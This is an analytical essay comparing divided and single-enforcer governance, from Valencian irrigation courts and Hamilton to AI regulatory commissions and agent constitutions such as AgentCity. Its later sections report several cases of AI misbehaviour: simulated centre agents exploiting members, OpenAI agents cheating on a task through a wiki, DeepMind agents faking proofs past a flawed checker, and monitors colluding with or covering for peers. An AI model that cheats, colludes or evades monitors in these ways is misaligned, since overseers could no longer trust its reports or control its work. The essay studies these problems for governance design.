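Historians of Spain have also challenged the Spanish cases. *Las instituciones de riego en la España del este* (2011) checked the eight principles against Valencia, Murcia, Orihuela and Alicante and concluded that some were absent at times. The article reports that most Spanish specialists disagree with the works Ostrom relied on, which presented the irrigation communities as democratic or held that the farmers could change the rules themselves. It still finds her theory useful for understanding how the communities worked. In *Las huertas valencianas*, Peris-Albentosa (2015) also called for updating her account and the two earlier ones she drew on. If large landowners chose the syndics, elections gave small farmers less protection than the table above suggests, though the neighbor waiting at the next gate would have given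 them some protection either way.

### When the strong dominate

The dispute over Spain leads to the general objection that having many centres does not stop a strong actor from dominating all of them. Even Ostrom's account of Alicante supports this objection. A farmer there needed 1.8 hectares to vote in the general assembly and 3.6 to serve on its executive commission, but 63% of the farms were smaller than one hectare, so most were too small to carry a vote. In 1739 the Spanish crown took over the dam that stored Alicante's water and held it for about a century. The farmers did not win the right to choose their own officials until 25 years after they got the dam back.

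Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* makes a similar objection to proposals that would give authority over AI to the communities it affects. It argues that nobody has shown how these communities would prevent capture by an organized or articulate minority. The people who attend public design sessions are mostly activists, academics and professional participants, not a fair sample of those affected.

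Cosmos Institute nevertheless defends a polycentric arrangement because AI companies would have to satisfy many separate bodies instead of capturing one regulator. A medical licensing body could refuse to certify practices that use unsafe tools, an insurer could charge doctors more for ignoring professional norms, and a public buyer could reject systems that fail a professional standard. Each could act without anyone else's permission, and each has something the company wants. The institute accepts that governments would still have to deal with a few larger problems, such as the theft of the most powerful models, and that no number of such bodies can undo the concentration of AI development in a handful of companies.

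A ruler could seize control in Alicante because everyone depended on one dam. The farmers of Valencia had no large reservoir upstream until 1951, so there was no single structure through which to control them. This contrast suggests that many masters can restrain a company if each has its own source of money, information and power, but much less so if they all depend on the company for one of these. They also restrain it much less if the company can pick the most lenient of them as its only master.

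A reader of the essay pointed out another difference. Ostrom's farmers used the water and wanted it to last. Taxi drivers who judge a new technology may call it unsafe because it threatens their jobs. So a professional body can escape capture by the AI companies and still serve its own narrow interest.

### How large a group can grow before its centre stops fearing exit

Farmers in Valencia could vote out a syndic, but they could hardly leave, because the right to water came with the land. Exit therefore needs a separate test, which *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) provides with a mathematical model and simulations with AI agents.

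In the model, agents can act alone or join a group under a centre, which makes decisions for its members and looks after its own interests. Every group loses the same fixed amount each round and splits the loss equally, so each member of a larger group loses less. Members also lose something by giving up control. The centre can exploit a member by taking a set amount from that member every round. Members cannot leave until the current period, or epoch, ends.

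The parameters in the simulations were as follows:

- the fixed cost κ is 1 per round;
- the loss from giving up control, ℓ, is 0.6 per round;
- the amount d that the centre can take from a member is 0.4 per round;
- an epoch lasts L = 5 rounds;
- after each round, play continues with probability δ = 0.99.

The smallest attractive group follows from a member's costs. An agent alone pays 1 per round. A member of a group of m, counting the centre, pays 1/m plus the 0.6 for lost control. If the centre behaves well, joining is worthwhile when

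1/m + 0.6 ≤ 1,

which means that m must be at least 2.5. In general the condition is m ≥ κ/(κ − ℓ). Since groups come in whole numbers, the smallest attractive group has three members.

The size of the largest accountable group depends on how much the centre can gain by exploiting a member. If it exploits one member from the start of an epoch, it takes 0.4 in each of five rounds. Because play might stop at any point, the expected number of rounds is about 4.90, and the expected gain is 0.4 × 4.90 = 1.96.

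The member then leaves, and the remaining members, including the centre, have to split the fixed cost among fewer people. The centre's share rises from 1/m to 1/(m − 1), an increase of 1/(m(m − 1)) per round. If nobody replaces the lost member, the centre pays this in every later round. With a 99% chance of continuing each time, all the rounds after the first epoch are together worth about 95.1. The centre therefore has no reason to exploit anyone as long as

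95.1 / (m(m − 1)) ≥ 1.96.

In a group of seven, the centre loses 2.26 when a member leaves, which is more than the 1.96 it would gain by exploiting that member. In a group of eight it loses only 1.70, so it gains overall from exploitation. Seven is therefore the largest accountable group. Exploiting several members at once does not change this limit, because the centre loses at least as much from each further departure as from the one before.

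With 30 agents in groups of three to seven, there must be between five and ten centres. A single centre for all 30 would minimise each member's share of the fixed cost, but it would lose almost nothing if one member left. Each member matters less to a centre as the centre grows, which is a reason to have many centres that does not depend on local knowledge or on different tasks needing different sizes.

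The upper limit is sensitive to how well exit works. If α is the chance that exploitation leads the victim to notice and leave, the general condition is

m(m − 1) ≤ ακδᴸ / (d(1 − δᴸ)).

The calculation above assumed that victims always notice and leave (α = 1). If they do so only half the time, the largest accountable group falls from seven to five, and if they never notice, no group is accountable. A longer lock-in also lowers the limit. With perfect detection, the limit is 16 if members can leave after every round, but three if they have to wait 20 rounds. A regulator whose clients need years to move elsewhere therefore has much less to fear from their departure, even if they all know that it has failed them.

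### What AI agents did when they could leave

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then ran five pairs of simulations in which AI agents played the game. Each simulation lasted 20 epochs and had 30 agents running on GPT-6 Luna, a smaller language model from OpenAI. In one simulation of each pair, a randomly chosen agent began as the centre of a group of all 30. In the other, everyone began independent, one volunteer became a centre, and the rest decided whether to join. After that, the rules were identical. Victims always noticed exploitation and always had to leave at the end of the epoch, so exit was as reliable as it could be.

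The researchers called an epoch polycentric if at least two groups of three to seven members existed at the same time. By this measure, 117 of the 200 epochs were polycentric, with at least eight in every simulation. Groups repeatedly grew, sometimes to 14 members, because belonging to a larger group took fewer resources. They then lost members after their centres exploited them, and formed again.

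| Result | One centre at the start | Independent agents at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Polycentric epochs | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Share of members' rounds spent under exploitation, after the first epoch | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Share of the gains from grouping that went to centres | 104.4% | 91.9% |

A share above 100% means that the members as a whole would have been better off alone. This was the result in four of the five simulations that started centralized. In all five that started decentralized, members came out slightly ahead, although centres still took more than nine-tenths of the gains. The comparison suggests that early concentration of authority has lasting effects, but five pairs are too few to say how large those effects are. In both conditions, members kept very little of what they had gained together, even with several centres and a guaranteed way out.

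This seems to be mainly because centres could replace the members they lost. In the theory, a departure permanently raises the centre's costs. In the simulations, agents who left one centre could join another immediately, and each time they chose a group, they had a 50% chance of being allowed back to a centre they had left earlier. Some centres wrote in their explanations that they expected their membership to recover.

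If a centre finds a replacement one epoch after losing a member, then in a group of seven it loses only about 0.11 from the departure, compared with a gain of 1.96 from exploitation. Exit would still deter the centre in a group of two, but a group that small would not attract members, so no group would be both attractive and accountable. A regulator is in a similar position if new investors arrive as fast as cheated ones leave.

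### Many centres and varied behavior

The researchers also tested whether a more capable model would treat members differently. They gave GPT-6 Sol, a larger model, the same decisions that Luna agents had faced, without showing it what Luna had done. Both models nearly always volunteered to become centres. But in 1,988 matched decisions about exploitation, Sol began to exploit at least one more member in 41.8% and Luna in 31.8%. Even in groups of three to seven, where the theory predicts good behavior, the figures were 31.5% for Sol and 20.8% for Luna.

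In the 440 cases where only Sol chose to exploit, Luna's written explanations were mostly about the higher costs that would follow from losing members, while Sol's were mostly about turnover and the chance of maintaining the group's size. These explanations may not reveal what caused the decisions, but they fit the view that exit deters a centre only if it expects its losses to last. Sol judged only copied situations, so the experiment does not show what a whole society of Sol agents would have done.

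Mukhopadhyay and colleagues distinguish structural polycentricity, the spread of authority over many centres, from behavioral diversity, whether those centres act differently in the same situation. A system can have ten independent centres and gain little from them if all ten exploit their members under the same conditions, as might happen if they all ran on one model and made the same mistakes. Someone who left one centre would then find the same treatment at the next. The comparison of Luna and Sol shows that the choice of model affects how a centre uses its power, but it does not show how alike several centres with the same model would be.

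The model also covers only failures in which a centre abuses its own members, not those in which an outsider pays the centre to neglect them. In the case of the trading fleet, the firm would pay the regulator, and the loss would fall on investors who might never find out. The payment would depend on how much the firm could earn from manipulation, whereas the centre in the model can gain only what its victims lose. The threat of exit might still help if investors could detect the neglect and leave, but the limit of seven members does not indicate how large a bribe that threat could deter.

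## The case for one strong enforcer

Dividing authority can leave rules unenforced, either because bodies that can each act alone leave the work to one another or because bodies that must agree first never act. Supporters of a single strong enforcer think these failures often do more harm than an occasional capture, and their argument is older than Montesquieu's case for separating powers.

### Hobbes and Hamilton on unity

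The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, after a civil war between king and Parliament. Chapter 29 lists things that weaken or dissolve a state. One is the belief that several bodies can share sovereignty, the final authority in a state. Hobbes thought that "powers divided mutually destroy each other". He described a government in which an assembly raises the money, one man commands, and new laws need the consent of both and of a third body. He considered this three factions, which would sometimes fail to agree on good laws and more often leave the state short of money. He also thought that people could not obey two authorities that both claimed to declare the law. A trading firm would be in that position if one country ordered it to disclose its clients and another ordered it to keep them secret.

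Hobbes's most general argument is that if the law binds the sovereign, somebody must be able to judge and punish the sovereign for breaking it. That judge becomes a new sovereign, who needs a judge in turn, and so on without end. Hobbes concluded that the sovereign cannot be subject to the civil law.

This regress is a problem for a chain of overseers in which each stands above the last, but not for a circle such as Valencia's water court, where the syndics judge cases from one another's canals. Hobbes could answer that a circle leaves nobody to settle the final dispute. That is a weakness, but divided governments have survived it better than he expected. The United States has lasted more than two centuries with divided powers, although it fought a civil war of its own.

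Alexander Hamilton, in *The Federalist 70* (1788), made a narrower case that has held up better. He defended a single president against proposals for several chief executives, or for one who needed a council's consent. He argued that one person can decide quickly, act vigorously and keep a secret, and that all of this gets harder as more people share the office. He also observed that people often oppose a plan because they had no part in making it, and that if they were consulted and disapproved, pride keeps them from giving way.

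He gave great weight to blame, which a lone official cannot shift to colleagues. In New York, the governor shared the power to appoint officials with a council. When they made a scandalous appointment, the governor blamed the council, the council blamed the governor's nomination, and the public never learned whose influence had decided it.

Hamilton also argued that a group is no safer than one person unless it is too large for its members to combine easily. A dozen people can easily conspire, and together they have more influence than any of them would alone, while a single official will be "more narrowly watched and more readily suspected".

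He did not want one body to do everything. He favored a large legislature, where disagreement slows decisions but improves them, and where opposition has to stop once a law has passed. In an executive, disagreement can obstruct a measure from beginning to end. For the trading fleet, his argument supports letting one inspector halt trading within minutes, but not letting that inspector also write the trading conditions and set the fines.

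### Duplication, gaps, blame and deadlock

Modern supporters of consolidation object first to the cost of having several regulators. If the home inspector and the foreign regulator both need to read the fleet's records, both must hire scarce experts, and the firm has to report everything twice. Legislatures often add to the problem. Critics blamed fragmented regulation for part of the 2008 financial crisis, and Congress responded in 2010 by adding new agencies to the existing ones.

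Gaps in oversight are more dangerous than duplication, because a body may do less when it knows that others are also watching. Stafford Hospital in England neglected its patients for years in the late 2000s, although many organizations had some duty to oversee it. A public inquiry led by the lawyer Robert Francis reported in 2013. Channel 4's *Mid Staffs inquiry calls for ‘fundamental change’* recounts that Francis described a "plethora of agencies, scrutiny groups, commissioners, regulators and professional bodies", and found that the extensive checks and balances had not worked. No organization, local or national, had grasped how bad things were. According to a summary by the Health Foundation, a British charity, the outside agencies' responsibilities were poorly defined between 2005 and 2009, which often left gaps. Francis also criticized a tendency to assume that monitoring or stepping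 in was somebody else's job.

The inquiry also gives a reason for caution about merging regulators, however. Francis found that constant reorganization had made matters worse because organizations lost what they had learned. Jennifer Dixon, then head of the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, doubted that it was wise to merge two of the national regulators afterwards. The Health Foundation quotes her as calling the history of such mergers "mixed at best".

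The inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in 2017, argued more firmly for a single body. It concluded in 2024 that responsibility for building safety was scattered among several government departments, local councils and commercial firms, and that this fragmentation had obstructed effective regulation. Its first recommendation to the government was to put the construction industry under one regulator. In its *Annual Report February 2026* (2026), the UK government accepts the idea in principle and expects to establish the regulator in 2028 or 2029, at least eleven years after the fire. Even if a merger is the right remedy, it may take too long for a technology that changes every few months.

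A similar gap could open in AI policy. The Trump administration asked Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI, and to rely on each sector's existing regulators. In *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights thinks this may work reasonably well for familiar uses of AI but would leave some of the most consequential ones ungoverned. For example, a bank regulator has little reason to ask whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

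Hamilton's complaint about blame also has a recent parallel. A 2026 American order made the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) jointly responsible for setting up classified tests of AI. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, asks who will be in charge, and points out that CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. If the tests miss a dangerous capability, each agency can blame the other two.

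Deadlock arises only where bodies or their members have to agree. The US Federal Election Commission has six members, at most three from the same party, and needs four votes to open an investigation, so three commissioners can block an investigation into their own side. Letting any enforcer act alone prevents deadlock, but it also makes it easier for each to wait for the others, which may leave gaps in enforcement. A single enforcer with one head would avoid both deadlock and these gaps.

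### A commission for AI

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who oversaw federal regulation in the Obama White House, made the case for a central American authority in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (September 2026). He set out sixteen short notes on the authority's design, which he called preliminary and tentative.

The commission would investigate AI companies, require regular reports from them, write binding rules and impose civil penalties. It could issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Courts could review the rules and penalties, and probably the emergency orders too. The commission might have to report on the dangers of AI within 90 days of its creation, perhaps in a secret and a public version. Sunstein left open whether it should license AI companies and whether the companies should pay for it.

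He preferred five members and a chair to a single head, because a group deliberates better and brings in more perspectives. Hamilton would have objected that a group of five is small enough to conspire and that its members could blame each other. But Hamilton was writing about command in emergencies, while most of the commission's work would be making rules and judging cases, where deliberation matters more. His objection still applies to the emergency orders, unless the chair can issue them alone.

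Sunstein also wanted the commission to be independent, in principle, to reduce political pressure. He doubted that Congress could still make it so, since the Supreme Court had ended most protection of agency heads against dismissal in *Trump v. Slaughter*. According to Lawfare, that decision takes an independent AI agency "off the table". As a substitute, Sunstein suggested that the president might publicly promise not to dismiss members without good cause, but he acknowledged that nobody could enforce the promise.

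This commission would hold all the powers that the constitutional tradition wants to keep apart, except those of the courts. It would write the rules, look for breaches and impose the first penalty. A company that captured it would gain much more than one that captured a licensing office.

### An international institution

Ten days after Sunstein's essay, the leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Frontier models are the most capable ones. Twenty countries and the European Commission signed the call at its launch, but the United States and China, where the leading developers are based, did not. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, and by mid-October the number had passed 30.

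The call makes three demands. Companies should test models before release and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to expertise. UN members should build on existing international mechanisms and "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

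This institution would be much weaker than Sunstein's commission. It could help detect a breach, but the text gives it no power to penalize anyone, so it would not be an enforcer. It would tell national enforcers that they need to act, and would bring them together when they do.

### Gadinis, Komaitis and Landau reply

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, objects to a central US agency for AI because the president would control it (*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, 2026). He reviewed the main proposals, including a cabinet department and an office with the power to block a model's release. In each, final authority rests with an official whom the president can dismiss at will. Days earlier, President Trump had written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

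Gadinis proposes a written standard for AI companies and independent auditors who check whether each company follows it. His model is international accounting. Accountants set up their own standards committee in 1973, and it remained a club until the SEC, the American securities regulator, refused to recognize its rules unless it changed. In 2001 reformers separated the board from the industry that paid for it. Board members began working full time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of public regulators gained a veto, but only over who sits on the board. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

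The history supports Gadinis's claim that experts outside government can write respected rules. It also shows how much those experts needed a strong public enforcer, because the club reformed when the SEC withheld something the club wanted. By Gadinis's account, the SEC now also answers to the White House. The accounting board has some protection because foreign regulators share the veto over its membership, and an AI standards board would probably need something similar.

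In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (2026), Konstantinos Komaitis responds to the Finnish and Norwegian call. He considers its demand for testing essential but has doubts about a new global institution. No single body runs the internet. One organization develops technical standards, another coordinates domain names and other identifiers, and regional registries coordinate the numbers that identify devices. After the Morris worm, an early piece of self-spreading software, disrupted much of the network in 1988, many separate response teams formed in different countries and industries. In 1990 they got a common forum, FIRST, for sharing what they learned.

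Komaitis wants AI safety institutes to develop the same way. Each would know its own country's languages and conditions, and common methods would let an evaluator in Nairobi compare results with one in London. This is meant to keep any single actor from controlling the knowledge needed to govern AI. He concedes that AI is far more concentrated than the internet, with a few companies holding most of the computing power and expertise.

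That concession matters, and so does a difference in motive. A network operator under attack usually wants help and has reason to share what it knows, while a company that has broken a safety rule may want to hide the violation. The internet bodies coordinate people who mostly want the network to work, so their success is better evidence that polycentric governance works for sharing information than that it works for punishing a powerful firm.

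The oldest of these replies defends duplication. The political scientist Martin Landau opened *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) with a flight that had a rudder problem. The pilot used other features of the aircraft to compensate and landed safely. Landau called an airliner "a very redundant system" and thought this explained its reliability and its ability to adapt. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) traces the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. Adding spare parts usually costs far less than making one part perfect.

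Suppose an inspector misses one serious violation in ten. If three such inspectors each checked everything and their errors were independent, all three would miss the same violation only once in a thousand cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). It might be impossible to train a single inspector to be that reliable.

Landau also argued that an organization with the minimum number of parts could not detect its own errors. That argument is his best reply to the complaint about wasted money. If the trading fleet's only inspector reports no manipulation, the public has nothing to check that report against until a second inspector examines the same trades.

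Ting (2003) pointed out in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* that this older theory treated the behavior of agencies as fixed. An inspector, unlike an aircraft's backup system, may make less effort because there are others. If each of the three inspectors relied on the others and missed half of all violations, together they would miss one in eight, which is worse than one careful inspector. In Ting's model, redundancy can help a political leader whose agencies have different goals from the leader's. It helps less if even one agency shares the leader's goals, and several agencies may then do worse than one.

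### Who guards a single enforcer

Defenders of a single enforcer have good arguments about speed, gaps and blame, but they must also explain what happens when somebody captures it. Their safeguard cannot be a second independent body, such as a court, an auditor or a legislature, because authority would then already be divided, and the dispute would only be about how many bodies there should be and what each may do.

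The British government faced this problem when the Grenfell inquiry wanted its construction regulator to certify building products too. Ministers refused because this would create "a new conflict of interest within the regulator", according to the UK government's *Progress report*. A regulator that had certified a dangerous cladding panel would have to investigate its own mistake. The government wants separate bodies to certify products under the regulator's supervision, and it is considering a standalone organization to investigate serious accidents.

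Most of the usual safeguards turn out to need another body too.

| Safeguard | Who has to act if the enforcer is captured |
|---|---|
| Review of its decisions | Judges |
| Dismissal of its head | The president or the legislature |
| A ban on later jobs in the industry | Whoever punishes officials for breaking the ban |
| Publication of its records | Someone who can read them and has the power to respond |
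| Elections | Voters, if they learn what has happened |
| Choosing its members by lot | Nobody, if the draw is honest |

Hamilton's own answer was elections, which come close to meeting the requirement because voters are not another office. But most voters never noticed the oil quotas that Stigler described, and a single enforcer controls much of the information that would reveal its failure. Drawing members by lot, as Murcia does for its water court, makes it hard to know whom to bribe. It does little against persuasion or dependence on the industry's information, because a firm can give the same misleading explanation to whoever is chosen.

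A defender could instead accept that capture will sometimes happen and argue that one enforcer does better on average. Suppose that an honest single enforcer would stop 90% of serious breaches and a captured one would stop none. A divided system, weakened by gaps and by some captured members of its own, would stop 60%. If c is the chance that the single enforcer is captured, it does better when

0.9 × (1 − c) > 0.6,

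which means that c must be below one third. If the capture is weak in Carpenter and Moss's sense, and the enforcer still stops 30% of breaches, it can be captured up to half the time and remain the better choice.

These figures are invented, but they show what the two sides need to measure. They leave out how long a capture lasts. A firm that has captured the only enforcer can keep breaking the rules until somebody notices and replaces the enforcer. That is tolerable when the harm is an overpriced airline ticket, but much less so when the harm is irreversible.

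## The case for dividing powers among AI agents themselves

Human officials have to understand what they police. If AI agents become too capable for them to understand, how those officials are organized may matter little, so some researchers want to build checks into the population of agents. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that artificial general intelligence may arrive as a society of agents that can do more together than any single model, and that people will have to learn to govern it.

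Two detailed constitutions for such a society come from the NetX Foundation, which has a stake in the idea because it is developing a blockchain and a token for AI agents. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) objects that an agent today often plans its own work, carries it out and judges the result, which he calls a "Logic Monopoly". Montesquieu objected to much the same arrangement in governments.

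### One task in AgentCity

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) presents the more concrete design, meant for agents with different owners who cannot inspect or command each other's agents. The agents work through a blockchain, a shared public record that no single participant can secretly rewrite. Agents write the rules as smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain, the software applies them automatically, and humans judge disputes. Ruan and Zhang reason that anyone can read the code an agent has voted for, even though nobody can see how the agent thinks.

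Suppose several investment firms want their agents to search a month of exchange records for signs of manipulation. One agent proposes how to split up the job and finds five sponsors. An agent called the Regulator publishes data on past performance, and the agents debate for up to three rounds in random speaking order. Each then ranks all the proposals, and the vote counts only if 60% take part. The proposal that beats the most others in head-to-head comparisons wins. Software checks it against a constitution written by humans, for example to see whether it stays within budget. An agent called the Codifier then enters the approved terms into a standard contract, and a program confirms that they match what the agents voted for.

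Agents then bid for each part of the work. The software scores a bid as

0.6 × (reputation × fit with the task) + 0.4 × (1 − price ÷ budget).

If the budget is 100, an established agent with a reputation of 0.9 and a fit of 0.8 scores 0.47 when it asks for 90. A newcomer with the same fit and the starting reputation of 0.5 scores 0.40 when it asks for 60, so the established agent wins despite charging 50% more.

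The winning agent does the search and must submit a digital fingerprint of its work record before anyone evaluates the result, which stops it from inventing a record later. A monitoring program compares the agent's behavior with its usual pattern and freezes the task if something looks wrong. For valuable tasks, several agents repeat the work to see whether they get the same answer, and people settle contested results. Any punishment falls on the agent's human owner, who can lose the money staked on its good conduct.

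| Branch | Who acts | Power over the others | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Agents vote, with help from official agents | Sets the budget, deadline and quality standard for the work | Cannot carry out the work or change how agents are scored |
| Execution | The winning agent, inside fixed software | Software can freeze suspicious work before any human responds | Cannot alter the contract |
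| Adjudication | A panel of at least five people | Can freeze agents, punish owners and amend the constitution | Cannot propose a task or carry one out |

Humans also control the settings that determine how agents are judged, including how fast reputations change, how much price counts in a bid, the minimum stake and the threshold for freezing a task. The agents have no power over the panel comparable to its power over them, although Ruan and Zhang describe the checks as mutual. The arrangement looks more like a human government delegating daily business to agents than like Madison's rival departments.

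### What Ruan and Zhang concede

The agents with the most authority are also the least guarded. Four official agents, which Ruan and Zhang call clerks, register the participants, run the debates, supply the evidence and write up the law. They cannot vote or hold stakes, and their contracts limit what they may do. But Ruan and Zhang assume that the clerks are trustworthy and leave the effects of corrupting one to future work. That is a large gap, because anyone trying to capture this economy would probably start with the clerks. A Regulator could sway a vote by leaving out unfavorable performance data, without breaking any rules.

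Ruan and Zhang claim only that their design makes capture not worth attempting, and they acknowledge other limits. A majority of owners acting in bad faith could capture the legislature. Small coalitions of agents may escape detection, especially if they coordinate only on important votes. If the human panel is compromised and most of the agents are hostile, the design has no defense left.

Even that claim depends on what the briber stands to gain. On a panel of seven, each member stakes a seventh of the job's value, and Ruan and Zhang assume that a briber must compensate five of them for their stakes. They think this cost, about 71% of the job's value, makes bribery irrational, which is true if the briber could gain less than that. A trading firm that wanted to suppress the search for manipulation might gain many times what the search was worth.

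The design has not yet been properly tested. Ruan and Zhang reported no results because their main experiment was still running, and their pilot studies used only five agents. They planned to have 200 agents work through ten projects over 200 rounds, under four arrangements ranging from no rules to the full constitution, and to run each arrangement ten times. About 15% of the agents would play hostile characters. Halfway through, the researchers would add 15 more hostile agents, remove 20 with high reputations and declare one finished project defective. They predicted that agents would complete more than 80% of the projects under the full constitution and fewer than 40% without rules.

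Even good results would leave the main question about capture open. Five of the added agents would vote as a bloc by submitting identical rankings, which Ruan and Zhang acknowledge is the easiest kind of collusion to detect. A program with fixed rules, which nobody can bribe or persuade, would also replace the human judges.

Ruan's earlier paper is more ambitious and less tested. It has the same three branches, but it adds more than sixty specialized institutions and sends disputes to a "Judicial DAO", an organization that makes decisions through rules on a blockchain. Ruan tries to prevent capture by assigning overseers by function rather than by closeness to those they oversee, so that overseers never belong to the same institution as those they oversee. This might make cosy relationships less likely, but the overseers could still depend on the same information or the same AI company. Ruan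 illustrates the scheme with a hypothetical cross-border securities settlement, not an experiment.

### Balancing AI at the level of society and the firm

Other proposals apply the constitutional idea outside populations of agents. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They argue that the law still treats AI as something familiar, such as a product or a platform, and so doesn't account for the power these systems have acquired. The EU's AI Act, for example, concentrates on how companies use a system, after they have made the main decisions about its design.

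The paper traces five kinds of power among the four actors: economic, epistemic (over what people know), narrative, authoritative and physical. It argues that AI systems, like states and companies, make consequential decisions and coordinate activity on a large scale, but it does not claim that they are persons. To keep any actor from gaining too much power, it proposes overlapping centres of authority at several levels, though only for liberal democracies with market economies.

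However, an actor can balance the others only if it is somewhat independent of them. A company that owns and directs a powerful AI system adds the system's power to its own. Treating the two as separate could even help the company avoid blame, since the trading firm could say that the fleet had manipulated the market by itself. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues recognize that the law is unclear about who is responsible when AI systems make a firm's decisions, and any rule based on their framework would have to settle this first.

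Hamilton Mann, a visiting scholar at the Wharton School, is more concerned with the power of individual systems. In *Why AI Needs a Separation of Powers*, Mann (2026) asks what happens when one algorithm sets its own rules, applies them and decides whether its results are acceptable. He told Rosenstein, in *Three Questions for Hamilton Mann, Author of Trias Algorithmica*, that some systems already combine three powers: they shape how people behave and think, they act with growing autonomy, and they produce output that people sometimes treat as the only possible judgment. A bank's lending system would hold all three if it defined a good borrower, refused loans and assessed its own refusals. Mann mainly asks what makes such power legitimate, and a system's accuracy alone would not make it so.

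Researchers at the Spanish bank Santander have built a more technical version. In *Towards Selection as Power*, de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026) let an agent reason freely but restrict its control over which options people see and which actions follow. They argue that an agent can steer a decision that a human formally makes by leaving out options it disfavors. This warning applies directly to AgentCity's Regulator, which selects evidence for others. In simulated financial cases, their controls stopped the agent from guaranteeing the outcome, although some options remained more likely to win. The tests excluded collusion among agents.

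Some developers already divide roles among agents for practical reasons. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects and review each other's findings. A separate arbiter agent then decided which findings were new and valid. An arbiter like this can catch honest mistakes, but that does not show it would resist agents trying to mislead it.

### Does an AI branch have anything to defend?

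*Federalist 51* relied on officials who would lose something personally if another office took their powers. Hardly anyone in AgentCity is in that position. The agents that vote on rules earn money and reputation for their owners by completing tasks. If the human panel began writing the rules itself, these agents could go on earning, so they would have little reason to defend the legislature. The clerks have no stakes at all, which makes them harder to bribe but also means they lose nothing by staying silent.

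The agents that vote are also the agents that do the work. Every agent that expects to bid for work benefits from a generous budget and a lenient quality standard, and can vote for both. Montesquieu's complaint about Venice, where one nobility filled three councils, applies here too. The human panel is the only clearly separate group.

Ruan and Zhang rely on software to enforce the division of powers, where Madison relied on officials' ambition. A legislature can ignore a written constitution, as Virginia's did, but an agent cannot carry out an action that the software blocks. This improves on "parchment barriers" for breaches that a program can detect, such as exceeding a budget. It does not help when agents approve a plan that passes every formal test but serves a narrow interest.

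Designers could try to supply the missing motive by rewarding an auditing agent for each fault it proves. Giving it the ambition Madison relied on, an interest in holding office, would be dangerous because people need to be able to replace an AI agent or switch it off. An auditor that fought to protect its position from other agents might also fight its human overseers. A limited reward for proven faults seems safer, although it would still tempt the auditor to exaggerate.

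Replacing human officials with AI agents could also weaken existing checks. Rozenshtein (2025) argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that human limitations constrained earlier expansions of presidential power, and that AI removes those constraints. Human officials can hesitate, refuse or resign. If every branch consisted of AI agents that obeyed the same person, that person would control all three branches.

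### Would the agents collude?

Dividing powers among AI agents fails if agents that should check each other cooperate against the people they work for. In Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026), the computer scientist Dawn Song warns that an AI monitor may protect a peer by not reporting the peer's failures. Ruan adds that agents that behave well alone can drift into collusion as they interact, and that examining them one at a time would not reveal it. He cites a simulated economy in which 31.4% of agents became deceptive during crises, although nothing explicitly rewarded deception. The deceptive agents gained wealth much faster than the honest ones.

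*Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a case from outside the laboratory, in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used a German wiki in June 2026 to exchange answers and cheat on an assigned task. They left about 18,000 posts, and OpenAI later acknowledged the incident. It shows that agents can coordinate against their operator's wishes when they all gain from it. But none of them had the job of catching the others, so the incident is weaker evidence of what an auditor would do.

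Whether an auditor would collude depends partly on how long the relationship lasts. Suppose an auditing agent gains 1 unit in each round that it overlooks a violation, and the arrangement has a 90% chance of continuing after each round. Its expected gain from staying silent is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 10 units, so a one-time reward for reporting would have to exceed 10 units. If a different auditor took over every round, a reward of just over 1 unit would be enough. With AI agents, however, replacing the auditor may help very little if the replacement is another copy of the same model and continues the bargain.

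The main reason to expect rivalry among agents is that their owners can have opposing interests. An agent that loses work to a dishonest competitor has a reason to expose it, just as a farmer in Valencia had a reason to watch his neighbor's gate. AgentCity makes little use of this rivalry. It detects misconduct through monitoring software, a statistical search for similar votes and human review, not through complaints from rivals. It puts confiscated money into a common treasury, whereas an accuser in medieval Castellón received a share of the fine.

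The best evidence that agents will oppose each other comes from a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the program that checked proofs. According to tbreak, a technology site, fake solutions then spread through a shared library to the remaining problems within 27 minutes. Constantin (2026) reports in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that 14% of the agents cheated, although their instructions forbade it, and about a quarter blew the whistle. The objectors examined the fake proofs, warned other agents, refused to continue and filed complaints without human prompting.

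All 100 agents ran on the same model, so a shared model does not guarantee that agents will take the same side. The objectors had no special office to defend and no obvious reward for objecting. Their behavior probably owed more to their instructions and training than to anything like ambition, the motive Madison relied on. This suggests that designers may not need that motive if they can train agents to care about the rule. However, this is only one experiment, and the cheating was easy to recognize.

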